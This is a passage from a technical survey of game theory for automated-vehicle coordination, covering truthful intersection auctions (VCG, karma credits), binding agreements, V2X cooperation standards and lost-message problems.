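Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built on Gigaflow in a smaller project, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, which gives more detail on reckless types. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and drew each driver's penalty for collisions at random between 0 and 1. Drivers with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other driver's penalty made little difference, so careful driving gave limited protection against someone who hardly minded a crash. A has the same problem with an inattentive B.

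Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 conflicts between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop or yield line, with both drivers set to the highest collision penalty. No pair collided, but the vehicle on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. When they hid the line from the vehicles, the order changed in only one case. The policy had learned a way to settle who goes first that differs from the traffic code. This is harmless between copies of the same network, but a human driver on the side road would expect to wait and might be confused when the car with priority stops.

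*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because policies trained this way may fail to coordinate safely with people. One remedy is to add some recorded human driving to the training, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

### Where priors come from

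Every method in this class needs a starting belief, such as the 10% prior in the crossing game. Engineers can estimate it from recorded traffic, as Deng did for driving styles, or choose it by hand, as designers of self-play simulators do with reward weights. The exact number often matters less than it seems to. In the crossing game, any prior between about 0.8% and 22% leads A to go after seeing B slow and to yield after seeing B keep its speed. The decision is more sensitive to how often each type slows, and with a collision loss of 10,000, A needs more evidence even if the prior is well estimated.

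Harsanyi's construction also requires the prior to be common knowledge. This stops the regress of beliefs about beliefs, because every higher-order expectation follows from the prior. Two cars with the same published software could share a prior, but a human driver does not know what probability an automated car assigns to inattention. Most of the planners described above avoid this problem by modelling the automated car's beliefs about the human but not the human's beliefs about the car. This makes them easier to compute, but they cannot anticipate that the human might bluff.

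Level-k models limit beliefs about beliefs to a fixed number of steps. In *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), a level-0 driver follows a simple rule, and a driver at any higher level k assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and responds as well as possible. Suppose level 0 always goes at the crossing. Level 1 then yields, level 2 goes because it expects the other to yield, and higher levels continue to alternate. Two level-1 cars both wait, and two level-2 cars collide. Even with this limit, A must therefore estimate another hidden type, B's level.

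The calculation also grows with the number of vehicles. If each driver can be hurried, cautious or inattentive, a car that meets three others has to consider 27 combinations of types, and one that meets seven has to consider 2,187. A planner can update its belief about each driver separately if their types are independent, but its best action still depends on all of them together. It can ignore vehicles whose paths do not cross its own, or average over a random sample of combinations. The sample has to include the rare dangerous drivers, since they are the reason for modelling types.

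## Rules that make vehicles report their urgency truthfully

A vehicle with a radio can ask another vehicle how urgent its trip is instead of inferring the urgency from its motion, but the answer may be false. In the three-vehicle queue, where each vehicle needs 2 seconds to cross and A, B and C lose 1, 3 and 2 units per second, A receives 6.67 units under the Shapley value for moving to the back. If A claims to lose 1.9 units per second instead of 1, the order stays the same, but A's payment rises to 8.77 units and its net gain rises from 2.67 to 4.77. B and C cannot detect the lie.

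Mechanism design is the branch of game theory used to find rules that lead self-interested players to a good outcome. At a crossing, the vehicles report their costs of delay to an intersection manager, usually a roadside computer, which sets the order of passing and the payments. Each vehicle chooses its own report, so the vehicles play a non-cooperative game with incomplete information. The theory assumes that the rules bind every vehicle, so each one obeys the order and pays.

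A mechanism is incentive-compatible if reporting the truth is each vehicle's best choice. Participation is voluntary if no vehicle expects to be worse off taking part than staying out. The budget balances if the payments add up to zero, so the manager neither keeps nor supplies money. Designers also want the mechanism to be efficient, which here means that it chooses the order with the lowest total cost of delay. Much of the theory concerns which of these properties can hold at the same time.

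### The second-price auction

Suppose A and B reach the crossing together and neither has priority. Going first is worth the equivalent of 4 seconds to A and 20 to B, whose passenger is late. Each sends the manager a sealed bid. The higher bidder goes first and pays the manager the other vehicle's bid. If both bid truthfully, B goes first and pays 4.

B's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays. Bidding above 20 changes the result only if A has bid more than 20, and B then pays more than 20 to avoid a loss of 20. Bidding below 20 changes the result only if A's bid lies between B's bid and 20, and B then waits although it could have gone first for less than 20. Bidding its true loss of 20 is therefore B's best choice whatever A bids. Unlike a vehicle in the Bayesian models, B does not need a prior about A.

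If the winner paid its own bid instead, B would have to guess A's bid and try to bid just above it. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) points out this flaw in an earlier auction for intersection reservations.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to any number of vehicles. The manager chooses the order π* that minimizes the total reported cost, and each vehicle pays for the delay it causes the others:

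pᵢ = Σ Cⱼ(π*) − min Σ Cⱼ(π), with both sums over all vehicles j other than i.

Cⱼ(π) is the cost that vehicle j reports for order π. The first sum is the other vehicles' total cost in the chosen order, and the second is their lowest possible total cost if vehicle i were absent.

Vehicle i's cost plus its payment equals the total cost of all vehicles minus an amount that i cannot influence. Vehicle i therefore does best when the manager minimizes the true total, which the manager does if i reports truthfully.

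In the queue, the manager chooses B, C, A. B delays C and A by 2 seconds each, so it pays 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. C delays only A and pays 2. A delays nobody and pays nothing. B can change its position by lying, but each lie raises its bill:

| B's reported cost per second | B's position | Cost of delay | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 (truth: 3) | First | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Second | 12 | 2 | 14 |
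| Below 1 | Last | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A comparison with the order of arrival (A, B, C) is less flattering to the mechanism.

| Vehicle | Cost in order of arrival | Cost of delay under VCG | Payment | Total under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 26 | 20 | 8 | 28 |

A was first in the old order and is now 4 units worse off with no compensation. A coalition would have paid it to move back. B pays as much as it gains in time, so only C benefits. The vehicles together lose 2 units compared with the order of arrival, because the manager keeps 8. Society gains 6 units only if the manager puts this money to good use.

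Returning the money to the same vehicles brings back the incentive to lie. With an equal split of the 8 units, each vehicle would receive 2.67. But A could report a cost of 1.9, which would raise the other two vehicles' payments to a total of 11.6 and A's share to 3.87, without changing the order. The manager can avoid this by giving the money to people whose reports did not affect the amount, such as users of other intersections.

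VCG also protects only against lies by single vehicles. If one company owns both B and C, C can report a cost just above 1 instead of 2. The order doesn't change and C still pays 2, but B's payment falls from 6 to about 4. This is a practical weakness because large fleets are likely to be among the first users.

### Buying priority from its owner

Under VCG, A loses a place that it arguably owned. A designer who respects this ownership has to make the trade voluntary for A, and then faces a limit that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983.

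Suppose vehicle A has priority and values keeping it at s, while vehicle B values obtaining it at b. Each knows only its own value, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. A has a reason to overstate s to get a higher price, and B has a reason to understate b to pay less. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no voluntary, budget-balanced scheme can always give priority to the vehicle that values it more. Any scheme that removes both incentives to misreport needs outside money, makes a vehicle take part against its interest or misses some worthwhile trades.

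VCG relies on outside money. With s = 4 and b = 20, B pays 4, which is what A loses, and A receives 20, which is what B gains. Someone else has to supply the missing 16, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

To see how much a scheme without subsidies loses, suppose s and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Perfect allocation would produce an average gain of 1/6 per encounter. Suppose instead that both vehicles name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if B's price is at least as high as A's. In one equilibrium, A asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2b/3 + 1/12 whenever a trade is possible, so they trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. The average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, where d = b − s, which is 9/64. This is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme of this kind can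 do better.

A fixed price does nearly as well. If priority always costs 0.5, A sells when s is below 0.5 and B buys when b is above it. Neither can gain by lying, the budget balances, and the trades capture 75% of the possible gain. When vehicles have only a second or two to decide, the simplicity may justify giving up the other nine percentage points. The designer needs to know roughly what priority is worth, because a badly chosen price would prevent most trades.

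The limit also depends on A owning priority outright. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that efficient trade is possible when the parties start with equal shares. Suppose a coin toss will decide who goes first unless A and B trade. Each names a price, and the vehicle that names the higher price goes first and pays half of that price to the other. With the same uniform values, each does best to name two-thirds of its true value if the other does too. The vehicle that values priority more then always goes first, and both expect to do better than with the coin toss. A strict first-come rule therefore makes later trading harder than a coin toss would.

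### Auctions for arriving traffic

*Information-Driven Autonomous Intersection Control via Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2019) adapts VCG to an intersection with a roadside manager. Vehicles within radio range report their value of time, and the manager assigns reservations and charges each vehicle for its effect on the others, using time tokens instead of money. A related Toyota patent application by Sayin, Lin and Shiraishi (2019) describes reserving the crossing for one of two vehicles when both have positive token balances.

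Rey and colleagues class this mechanism as truthful only in a static sense, because it assumes that the manager knows all the participants when it sets the payments. At a real intersection, more vehicles arrive while the first ones wait. Static payments don't account for the delay that a vehicle going first may also cause these newcomers, or for the possibility that several of them may go ahead of a vehicle that bid low.

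Their own mechanism also charges vehicles for the delay they are expected to cause future arrivals. Each vehicle bids once, when it reaches the front of its lane, and the manager serves the highest bidder first. The manager uses a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, to track how many lanes have higher bidders, lower bidders or no vehicles. From this, it calculates how long a vehicle with a given bid will wait and how much delay that vehicle will cause.

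In one example with three lanes, each vehicle needs 1 second to cross, and each second an empty lane has a one-in-three chance of receiving a newcomer. A passenger whose time is worth $7 an hour, or 0.19 cents a second, arrives to find a higher bidder in one of the other lanes and a lower bidder in the other. The passenger can expect to wait 1.25 seconds and pays 0.45 cents, 0.32 for delaying the lower bidder and 0.13 for delaying future arrivals. The lower bidder, whose time is worth about $6 an hour, is delayed by more than the 1 second the passenger takes to cross, because newcomers may overtake it in the meantime. The static rule would charge only for that 1 second, about 0.17 cents.

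Rey and colleagues then simulated a million vehicles at a four-lane intersection, with values of time between $5 and $10 an hour. Under static VCG, some vehicles lowered their total cost by exaggerating their urgency, as expected if priority is too cheap. (The paper's introduction describes the opposite misreport, bidding too low.) Under the new mechanism, truthful reporting was best almost everywhere.

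That result requires an accurate model of arrivals. When half the arrival probability was on the eastern lane and a tenth on the northern one, the simple model gave the right incentives only on the lane whose arrival rate matched the average. A more detailed model that tracks every lane separately restored the incentive to report truthfully on all four. It took just under 0.1 seconds per vehicle with four lanes, over 10 seconds with six and over 1,000 seconds with eight. The simple model stayed below about 0.1 seconds even with eight lanes, so a large intersection with uneven traffic would have to use the simple model, which would leave some vehicles with an incentive to lie.

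An urgent vehicle may also be stuck behind a less urgent one. The mechanism of Rey and colleagues doesn't take its urgency into account until it reaches the front. In *Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013), the vehicles behind can add their bids to the leader's. The winning lane pays the second-highest total, which its vehicles split in proportion to their bids. Rey and colleagues class the design as truthful for a fixed set of vehicles, but splitting the payment gives vehicles a reason to free-ride. If two vehicles in one lane bid 3 and 2 against a rival lane's total of 2, they win and pay 1.2 and 0.8. If the second vehicle had bid nothing, the lane would still have won and that vehicle would have paid nothing.

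### Human drivers in the auction

Human drivers cannot bid every few seconds, and many cars have no radio. A traffic light can still show drivers the result of an auction, and the Toyota application includes a message that turns the light green for the vehicle with the reservation. In *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), connected vehicles within a set distance of the signal bid for green time, and their bids change with the time they have already waited. However, the model assumes that each user's value of time is known, so it does not account for users' incentive to lie about it.

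For a car that cannot bid, the manager can enter a default cost of delay, such as the local average. VCG remains truthful for the other vehicles because none of them can change this figure. But the resulting order may be wrong. If A in the queue is human-driven and the default is 2.5 units per second, the manager chooses the order B, A, C, which has a true total cost of 22 instead of 20. Drivers in a hurry lose the most because the default understates their urgency.

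### False passing times

Some automated intersections serve vehicles in the order of the passing times they request, so vehicles can misreport these times as well as their urgency. In *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018) analysed two vehicles that each prefer to cross at a certain moment and dislike crossing earlier or later. Each must cross at exactly the time the intersection manager assigns.

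Suppose two vehicles both want to start crossing at second 10, and each needs 2 seconds to cross. If both request second 10, a coin toss decides which goes then and which waits until second 12. Either could avoid the toss by requesting a slightly earlier time, which gives the other a reason to request an even earlier one. If both can arrive early enough, the requests stop getting earlier at second 9. One vehicle then crosses 1 second early and the other 1 second late, so neither gains by requesting an earlier time. If the penalty for each vehicle is the square of its deviation from second 10, the total penalty is 2 with these early requests and 4 with honest ones.

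Lying thus improves the result in this case, but there are often several equilibria, and if the vehicles expect different ones, their requests may not form an equilibrium at all. Sayin and colleagues therefore add a program that submits requests for both vehicles. The vehicles report their true preferences, and the program plays the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. Neither vehicle gains by misreporting, and no payments are needed. But the analysis covers only two vehicles with the same cost function, so the method cannot give an urgent trip priority over a relaxed one.

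A later design from Sayin's group also works without payments, and vehicles do not report their urgency. In *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025), a planner shifts the timestamps of vehicles' requests according to their routes. A vehicle on an overused route is treated as if it had asked later, so it waits longer, which encourages drivers to choose other routes. In experiments on the Sioux Falls road network, a common test case, this closed up to 71% of the efficiency gap between selfish and optimal route choice. The design helps with congestion across a city, but it treats two vehicles on the same route alike even when their urgency differs.

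### Credits that money cannot buy

A truthful auction reveals how much people will pay to go first, which is not the same as how much they need to. A rich passenger on the way to lunch may truthfully bid more than a poor one who is late for work. Carlino and colleagues made an early attempt to reduce this effect by adding a "benevolent system agent" that bids to keep travel times reasonable. Karma schemes replace money with credits that a vehicle earns by yielding and spends by going first.

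*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a scheme for intersections. When two vehicles meet, each bids some of its credits. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose A and B have 9 credits each, B is late and bids 6, and A bids 2. B goes first and drops to 3 credits, while A rises to 15 and can outbid most vehicles when it is late itself. The paper's scheme limits how many credits a vehicle can hold, so B pays only as much as A can receive without exceeding that limit.

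Later versions share the winners' payments among all users. A vehicle's balance changes from k to k − p + g, where p is its payment and g is its share of all payments. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends this rule to resources with room for several users, where the highest bidders get the places. The average balance per user stays constant, so the scheme can run indefinitely without new credits.

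Credits have no use outside the scheme, so their value comes from being usable in future encounters. Censi and colleagues calculated equilibrium bids for vehicles that discount the future by a factor α at each encounter. When α = 0, vehicles disregard the future, and an urgent vehicle bids all its credits. As α approaches 1, vehicles save more credits.

The simulation covered 200 vehicles over 1,000 days. At each encounter, a vehicle was equally likely to lose 3 or nothing by waiting. Random priority therefore gives an average loss of 1.5 per encounter, and a controller that has access to every vehicle's urgency can halve this to 0.75. With α = 0.85, the karma equilibrium came very close to such a controller in both the average loss and the spread of losses between vehicles. With α = 0 it did much worse, though still better than random priority. A tourist leaving town tomorrow is like a vehicle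 with α = 0, so the scheme suits regular road users best.

### Whether karma stops exaggeration

Karma bids are not strictly truthful reports of urgency. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the value of a credit depends on a vehicle's balance and future needs as well as its present urgency. Someone who has to catch a flight tomorrow may therefore bid nothing today. The paper argues that truthfulness is unnecessary if the equilibrium sends the more urgent vehicle first. In its simulations, this nearly always happened when vehicles gave enough weight to future outcomes.

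The limited budget discourages vehicles from exaggerating their urgency, as payments do in VCG. A vehicle can act as if every trip were urgent, but it then has no credits left for a trip that really is. To test this, Elokda and colleagues took vehicles that were urgent 10% of the time and added others that were urgent more often. They compared karma with a controller that has access to every vehicle's urgency and always favours the more urgent one.

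| Often-urgent vehicles | Encounters they win under karma | Encounters they win under the informed controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all, urgent 20% of the time | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% of all, urgent 50% of the time | 43.6% | 68.0% |
| Half of all, urgent 20% of the time | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| Half of all, urgent 50% of the time | 46.2% | 60.0% |

Under karma, a driver who often reports being in a hurry therefore gets no extra priority, whether the urgency is real or pretended. Elokda and colleagues consider this fair, because the scheme compares a person's trips with each other rather than one person's needs with another's. But a midwife who is often in a hurry for good reason also goes first in less than half of her encounters. The operator could give her extra credits, but would then have to check her claim, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

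Patience brings a smaller advantage. When half the vehicles had α = 0.7 and half had α = 0.99, the second, more patient group built up larger balances and went first more often. A tax of 0.005k² credits on a balance of k, shared equally among all vehicles, evened out these differences. The tax is half a credit on a balance of 10 and 2 credits on a balance of 20.

### Human bidders

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the idea on 400 people recruited online, in 20 groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired participants at random, told them how much winning was worth to them, and gave them 10 seconds to bid. In half the groups, winning was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability. In the others, it was worth 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. Participants earned more money for scoring more points, so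 they had a reason to save credits for valuable rounds.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored above what random allocation would be expected to give. The differences ranged from −0.87% to 17.26%, with medians of 5.2% when urgency was frequent and moderate and 9.1% when it was rare and high. Always giving priority to the more urgent person would have raised expected scores by 33% and 50% respectively, so the typical group achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Participants' main mistake was bidding too much in low-urgency rounds.

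Elokda and colleagues also ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation. Every tenth did better with karma except the bottom one, which did worse and consisted largely of people who had stopped taking part and whose bids the computer set to zero. The finding supports the claim that karma helps most active users, but it compares positions in a ranking, so it does not show that every individual gained.

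These results may understate what automated vehicles could achieve, because software would not bid in a hurry or lose interest. Participants whose bids were on average within about one credit of the equilibrium got nearly the full predicted gain. In *To Spend or to Gain*, Berriaud, Frazzoli and Elokda (2024) designed a bidding strategy that a vehicle could use to learn from experience. They prove that the strategy becomes optimal over time against a stable population of rival bids, and that universal adoption is close to an equilibrium when there are many users. The passenger would still have to tell the car how urgent the trip is, but would have little reason to exaggerate, because the software would be spending the passenger's own credits.

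Outside the laboratory, food banks in the United States bid for donated food with credits called shares. Elokda and colleagues report that the system increased participation and made donations flow more freely. Researchers have also modelled karma for other transport problems. In *CARMA* (2022), commuters bid for a fast lane, and the payments go back to all commuters at the end of each day. *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) simulates drivers competing for charging places. Karma gave the highest average payoff of the methods compared and greatly shortened the wait for urgent users, although the average wait was longer than when the driver with the earliest deadline charged first. Drivers at a charging station have far more time to bid than vehicles approaching a crossing.

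## Can agreements between vehicles be made to bind?

Coalition models and payment rules assume that vehicles will wait when told to and pay what they owe. Without that guarantee, vehicle A has no reason to sell its priority to vehicle B, so a cooperative model is justified only if a vehicle loses more than it gains by breaking a promise.

How firmly an agreement can bind a vehicle also depends on what the vehicle has promised. A promise to pay can be absolute, because a court or a payment system can collect the money afterwards, but a promise to move in a certain way must leave the car free to brake if a child runs into the road.

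### Sources of commitment

Agreements are simplest to make binding when the same operator owns both cars. The operator can program its cars to keep agreements with each other, and it has no reason to make one break an agreement, because it bears the delays of both. But the operator is then a single decision-maker solving an optimization problem, and its instructions do not bind another company's cars.

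A roadside manager can cover cars from all owners. In the best-known design, Autonomous Intersection Management by Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, an approaching car asks to reserve the space and time it needs to cross. The manager grants the request if it does not conflict with earlier reservations, and a car without a reservation may not enter. The manager cannot control the brakes, so the scheme binds only cars whose software obeys it. *Cooperative Maneuvers of Highly Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections* (Koopmann, Puch and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Sharon and Stone that the scheme brings little or no improvement if fewer than 90% of vehicles are automated.

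Koopmann and colleagues report that manufacturers commonly require a vehicle's own controller to make every safety-critical decision, partly for legal reasons. Their roadside manager therefore only recommends manoeuvres, and a car accepts a recommendation only if it suits the car's own goals. The cars compare their payoffs in a table and choose a Nash equilibrium. The game is non-cooperative, although the paper's title uses the word "cooperative".

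Certified software could make promises credible between vehicles with no shared history. An inspector would check that a car yields when it has promised to, unless it detects a danger, and the car would send proof of certification with its messages. The exception for danger weakens this scheme because the other car often cannot tell whether the first really detected a hazard. A software update could also change the behaviour the inspector approved.

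Liability law works after the event, and signed radio messages could serve as evidence that a driver or manufacturer caused a crash by breaking a promise. But a loss of 4 seconds is too small to take to court, so small breaches would need automatic fines. If breaking a promise to yield saves 4 seconds and the authorities detect one breach in ten, a fine deters the driver only if it exceeds the value the driver places on 40 seconds.

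Vehicles that meet repeatedly can enforce promises themselves. When B buys A's priority for the equivalent of 12 seconds, each vehicle gains 8, but B can save the 12 by not paying. Suppose A would never trade with B again after a default, and every future meeting would offer B the same gain of 8. If the probability of another meeting is always δ, B does better to pay when

8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12,

which means δ must be at least 0.6. Two delivery vans on the same morning route might meet this condition, but two strangers in a large city would not. A shared record of defaults could extend the threat to strangers, though it would require vehicles to keep a recognizable identity. V2X systems change vehicles' identifiers regularly to make tracking harder, so reputation conflicts with privacy.

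### The four classes in SAE J3216

SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, divides cooperation between road users into four classes in its document J3216. FAME, a European project, reproduces the 2021 edition's definitions in an online glossary.

| Class | What the messages contain | Effect on the crossing game |
|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | The sender's position and speed, and what its sensors detect | A learns that B is approaching behind a parked van |
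| B: intent sharing | The sender's own plan | A learns that B plans to yield |
| C: agreement seeking | Plans for several vehicles, with acceptance or refusal | A and B agree that B will yield |
| D: prescriptive | An instruction to a particular road user | A roadside manager orders B to yield, and B obeys |

The first two classes change what vehicles know. Under FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), receivers may use the information as they like, for example to adjust their speed to a car they cannot see. Sharing status reduces imperfect information.

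With intent sharing, B also sends A its planned next move, which can select an equilibrium without binding either vehicle. If B announces that it will yield and A believes it, A goes, and B then has no reason to change its plan. An announcement that B will go first is less reliable, because B benefits if A believes it whether or not B is prepared to brake, and A can send the same message.

The other two classes concern commitment. In agreement seeking (Class C), a vehicle can also propose what others should do, and they can accept or refuse. According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), vehicles may depart from the agreed plan depending on circumstances, and each must drive competently whatever the others do. Class C therefore lets vehicles make promises, but any incentive to keep them has to come from outside the class.

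Class D does include an obligation. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) says it does not require the receiver's willingness, because the parties have agreed beforehand to obey certain commands. Its examples are transport authorities and fleet operations centres that direct vehicles under their control. These correspond to the roadside manager and common ownership, respectively. Human-driven vehicles cannot take part, because their radio equipment does not control the brakes. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) applies Class D to a merge directed by roadside equipment and sets out a procedure for testing it in simulation or on a test track.

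*Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from the European standards body ETSI, treats prescription more cautiously. The sender needs special permission from an authority, for instance for a police or rescue operation. The receiving vehicle first checks whether the message is correct and relevant. Joint action begins only once all the required vehicles have accepted, which makes prescription close to agreement seeking. ETSI leaves open what responsibilities manufacturers will have after they sell a fully automated vehicle, and what laws will cover such orders.

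J3216 is an information report that defines terms. In the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), SAE says it does not mean to suggest that automated driving needs this kind of cooperation to be safe.

### Standards for negotiating a manoeuvre

Vehicles from different makers can agree on a manoeuvre only if they use the same messages. In ETSI's design, a vehicle starts by requesting help with a manoeuvre or offering it to another vehicle. The receiver can reply in several ways:

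- It accepts or refuses explicitly.
- It changes the planned path in its regular status messages, which the other vehicle takes as an answer.
- It chooses among alternatives or makes a counter-proposal, in one or more rounds.

If a roadside station suggests the manoeuvre, all the vehicles concerned have to accept before it begins. ETSI notes that negotiation among several vehicles may find the best paths for everyone, but takes more rounds. If traffic changes during the manoeuvre, the vehicles have to revise it.

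SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) defines message sets and protocols between vehicles. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu report in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) that ETSI's own specification was still in progress in January 2026. They tested the messages on a proving ground with two vehicles. One announced a cut-in, and the other, driven by an automated highway system, slowed down to open a gap. The tests show that the exchange works in real time when both vehicles cooperate, but neither vehicle had an incentive to break the agreement.

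*Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) is closer to the crossing game. It describes physical tests of a priority-based system that also shares the paths of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) argue that a coordinated manoeuvre succeeds only if vehicles know each other's intentions accurately. Class C therefore depends on the information that class B supplies.

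### Radios on the road in 2026

Few cars can yet take part in any such agreement. In China, carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X, a cellular form of V2X, in the first half of 2026. That was 4.03% of the market, according to the news report *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* ("Will future vehicles be required to have C-V2X?") (范, 2026). Even if 4.03% of all cars on the road had the radio, both cars would have it in only about one random encounter in 600.

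This gives a carmaker little reason to fit the radio before others do. A C-V2X supplier's executive told 范 that some manufacturers consider the radio a weaker selling point than a large screen. Governments can solve this with a mandate. A draft Chinese standard published in July 2026 would require the radio in all new commercial buses, coaches and trucks from 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source reported that work had begun on a mandatory standard for vehicles. India plans to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028.

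Europe has no such requirement. The European Commission adopted a regulation on connected transport systems in 2019, but Parliament and the Council objected and it never took effect. The Commission's *On the implementation of Directive 2010/40/EU* (April 2026) described new specifications as still at an early stage, with a supporting study due to start that year. In September 2025, a group of European countries and industry partners released a first common communication profile, which covers a short-range radio derived from Wi-Fi rather than the cellular version that China and India have chosen.

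The US Department of Transportation's (USDOT's) *Saving Lives with Connectivity* sets targets for 2028, including V2X on 20% of the National Highway System and at a quarter of signalized intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports demonstrations in which roadside equipment communicated with both factory-installed and aftermarket V2X radios in cars. During heavy rain at one site, drivers could barely see the traffic lights, but the system continued to send the signal status and warn of possible red-light violations.

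These uses mostly belong to class A. China's new-car safety programme similarly tests whether C-V2X can warn of rear-end collisions, hidden crossing vehicles and crashed cars. Such warnings are useful even without commitments between vehicles. Fitting more radios will therefore give vehicles better information long before it lets them make enforceable agreements.

### When messages get lost

Radio messages can fail to arrive, which creates a problem even for vehicles that intend to keep their promises. Computer scientists call this the coordinated-attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills can win only by attacking together, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. If some exchange of messages made a joint attack certain, there would be a shortest such exchange. Its last messenger might not arrive, so the sender would have to attack either way, and the receiver would have to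 attack even without that message. The last message would then be unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would be enough. This is a contradiction, so no finite exchange can make a joint attack certain.

In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein turned this into a game with payoffs, called the electronic mail game. In a driving version, vehicles A and B could each save 4 seconds through a tightly timed merge if the road is clear and both take part. A vehicle that starts when the road is blocked or the other holds back must brake hard and loses the equivalent of 20 seconds. A vehicle that holds back loses nothing. The road is clear half the time, and only A can see whether it is. If it is clear, A's radio automatically sends B a message saying so, B's radio confirms, A's radio confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so the exchange lasts 100 messages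 on average.

Even so, neither vehicle ever starts in the only equilibrium:

1. If A sees that the road is blocked, it holds back.
2. If B receives nothing, the road is almost certainly blocked, so B holds back too.
3. If A has sent one message and received no reply, either its message or B's reply was lost. The first is slightly more likely, because B can reply only if the message arrived. B is therefore more likely than not to be holding back, and A would lose more than 8 seconds on average by starting.
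4. If B has replied once and received nothing more, the same reasoning applies to A, and so on for any number of messages.

After 50 messages, both vehicles know the road is clear, and each knows that the other knows it. They still lack common knowledge that it is clear, which prevents the merge in this game.

Fewer confirmations solve the problem here. Suppose the radios send one request and one reply. B starts if it receives the request, and A starts if it receives the reply and otherwise holds back. B's only risk is that its reply gets lost and it starts alone, so it gains 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 20 = 3.76 seconds on average. B always starts when it replies, so A can rely on the reply, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. The equilibrium breaks down if B loses more than 396 seconds by starting alone, so the merge needs a way out that limits this loss, such as enough room for B to drop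 back safely.

Right of way is easier to settle because yielding is safe whatever the other vehicle does. B can promise to yield and then wait, without needing a confirmation, and A goes only if the promise arrives. If the promise is lost, both stop and lose 6 seconds each in the crossing game. If 1% of promises are lost, their average total delay rises from 4 seconds to 4.08.

The opposite arrangement is dangerous. If A announces that it will go and then goes without waiting for an answer, a lost message can lead to a collision. So the vehicle that gives up priority should make the promise, and the other should stop by default. The promise also needs an expiry time, or B could wait indefinitely for a vehicle that never received it. Cancelling the promise with a second message would be unsafe, because A might miss the cancellation and go.

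Vehicles can also confirm an agreement by acting on it. ETSI counts vehicles' regular status broadcasts as implicit acknowledgements, since they show whether a vehicle is following the plan. Vehicle A can also check with its own sensors that vehicle B is slowing down, without relying on the radio.

### The Tongji method

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai tried to coordinate connected cars in traffic that includes human drivers, who make no commitments. Their method, presented in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, uses a potential game, with one shared function for all the vehicles.

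Each vehicle's payoff has two parts. The first depends only on its own progress and comfort. The second is larger the further apart in time it and each other vehicle would reach the point where their paths cross. The shared function adds up the first part for every vehicle and counts the second once per pair. About ten times a second in the field tests, the program repeats these steps:

1. It finds the actions for all vehicles, including human-driven ones, that maximize the shared function over the next eight time steps.
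2. The CAVs carry out their actions, while the human drivers do as they like.
3. It compares what each human driver did with the action it had calculated, and revises two weights, one for the driver's own progress and one for avoiding conflict.
4. It recalculates how much each vehicle matters to the whole group, using the Shapley value, and gives vehicles in the middle of a conflict more weight.

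The Shapley value thus determines how much attention a vehicle gets, and no vehicle receives a payment. No agreement binds the vehicles. The CAVs follow the plan because they run the same program, and the method predicts what human drivers will do.

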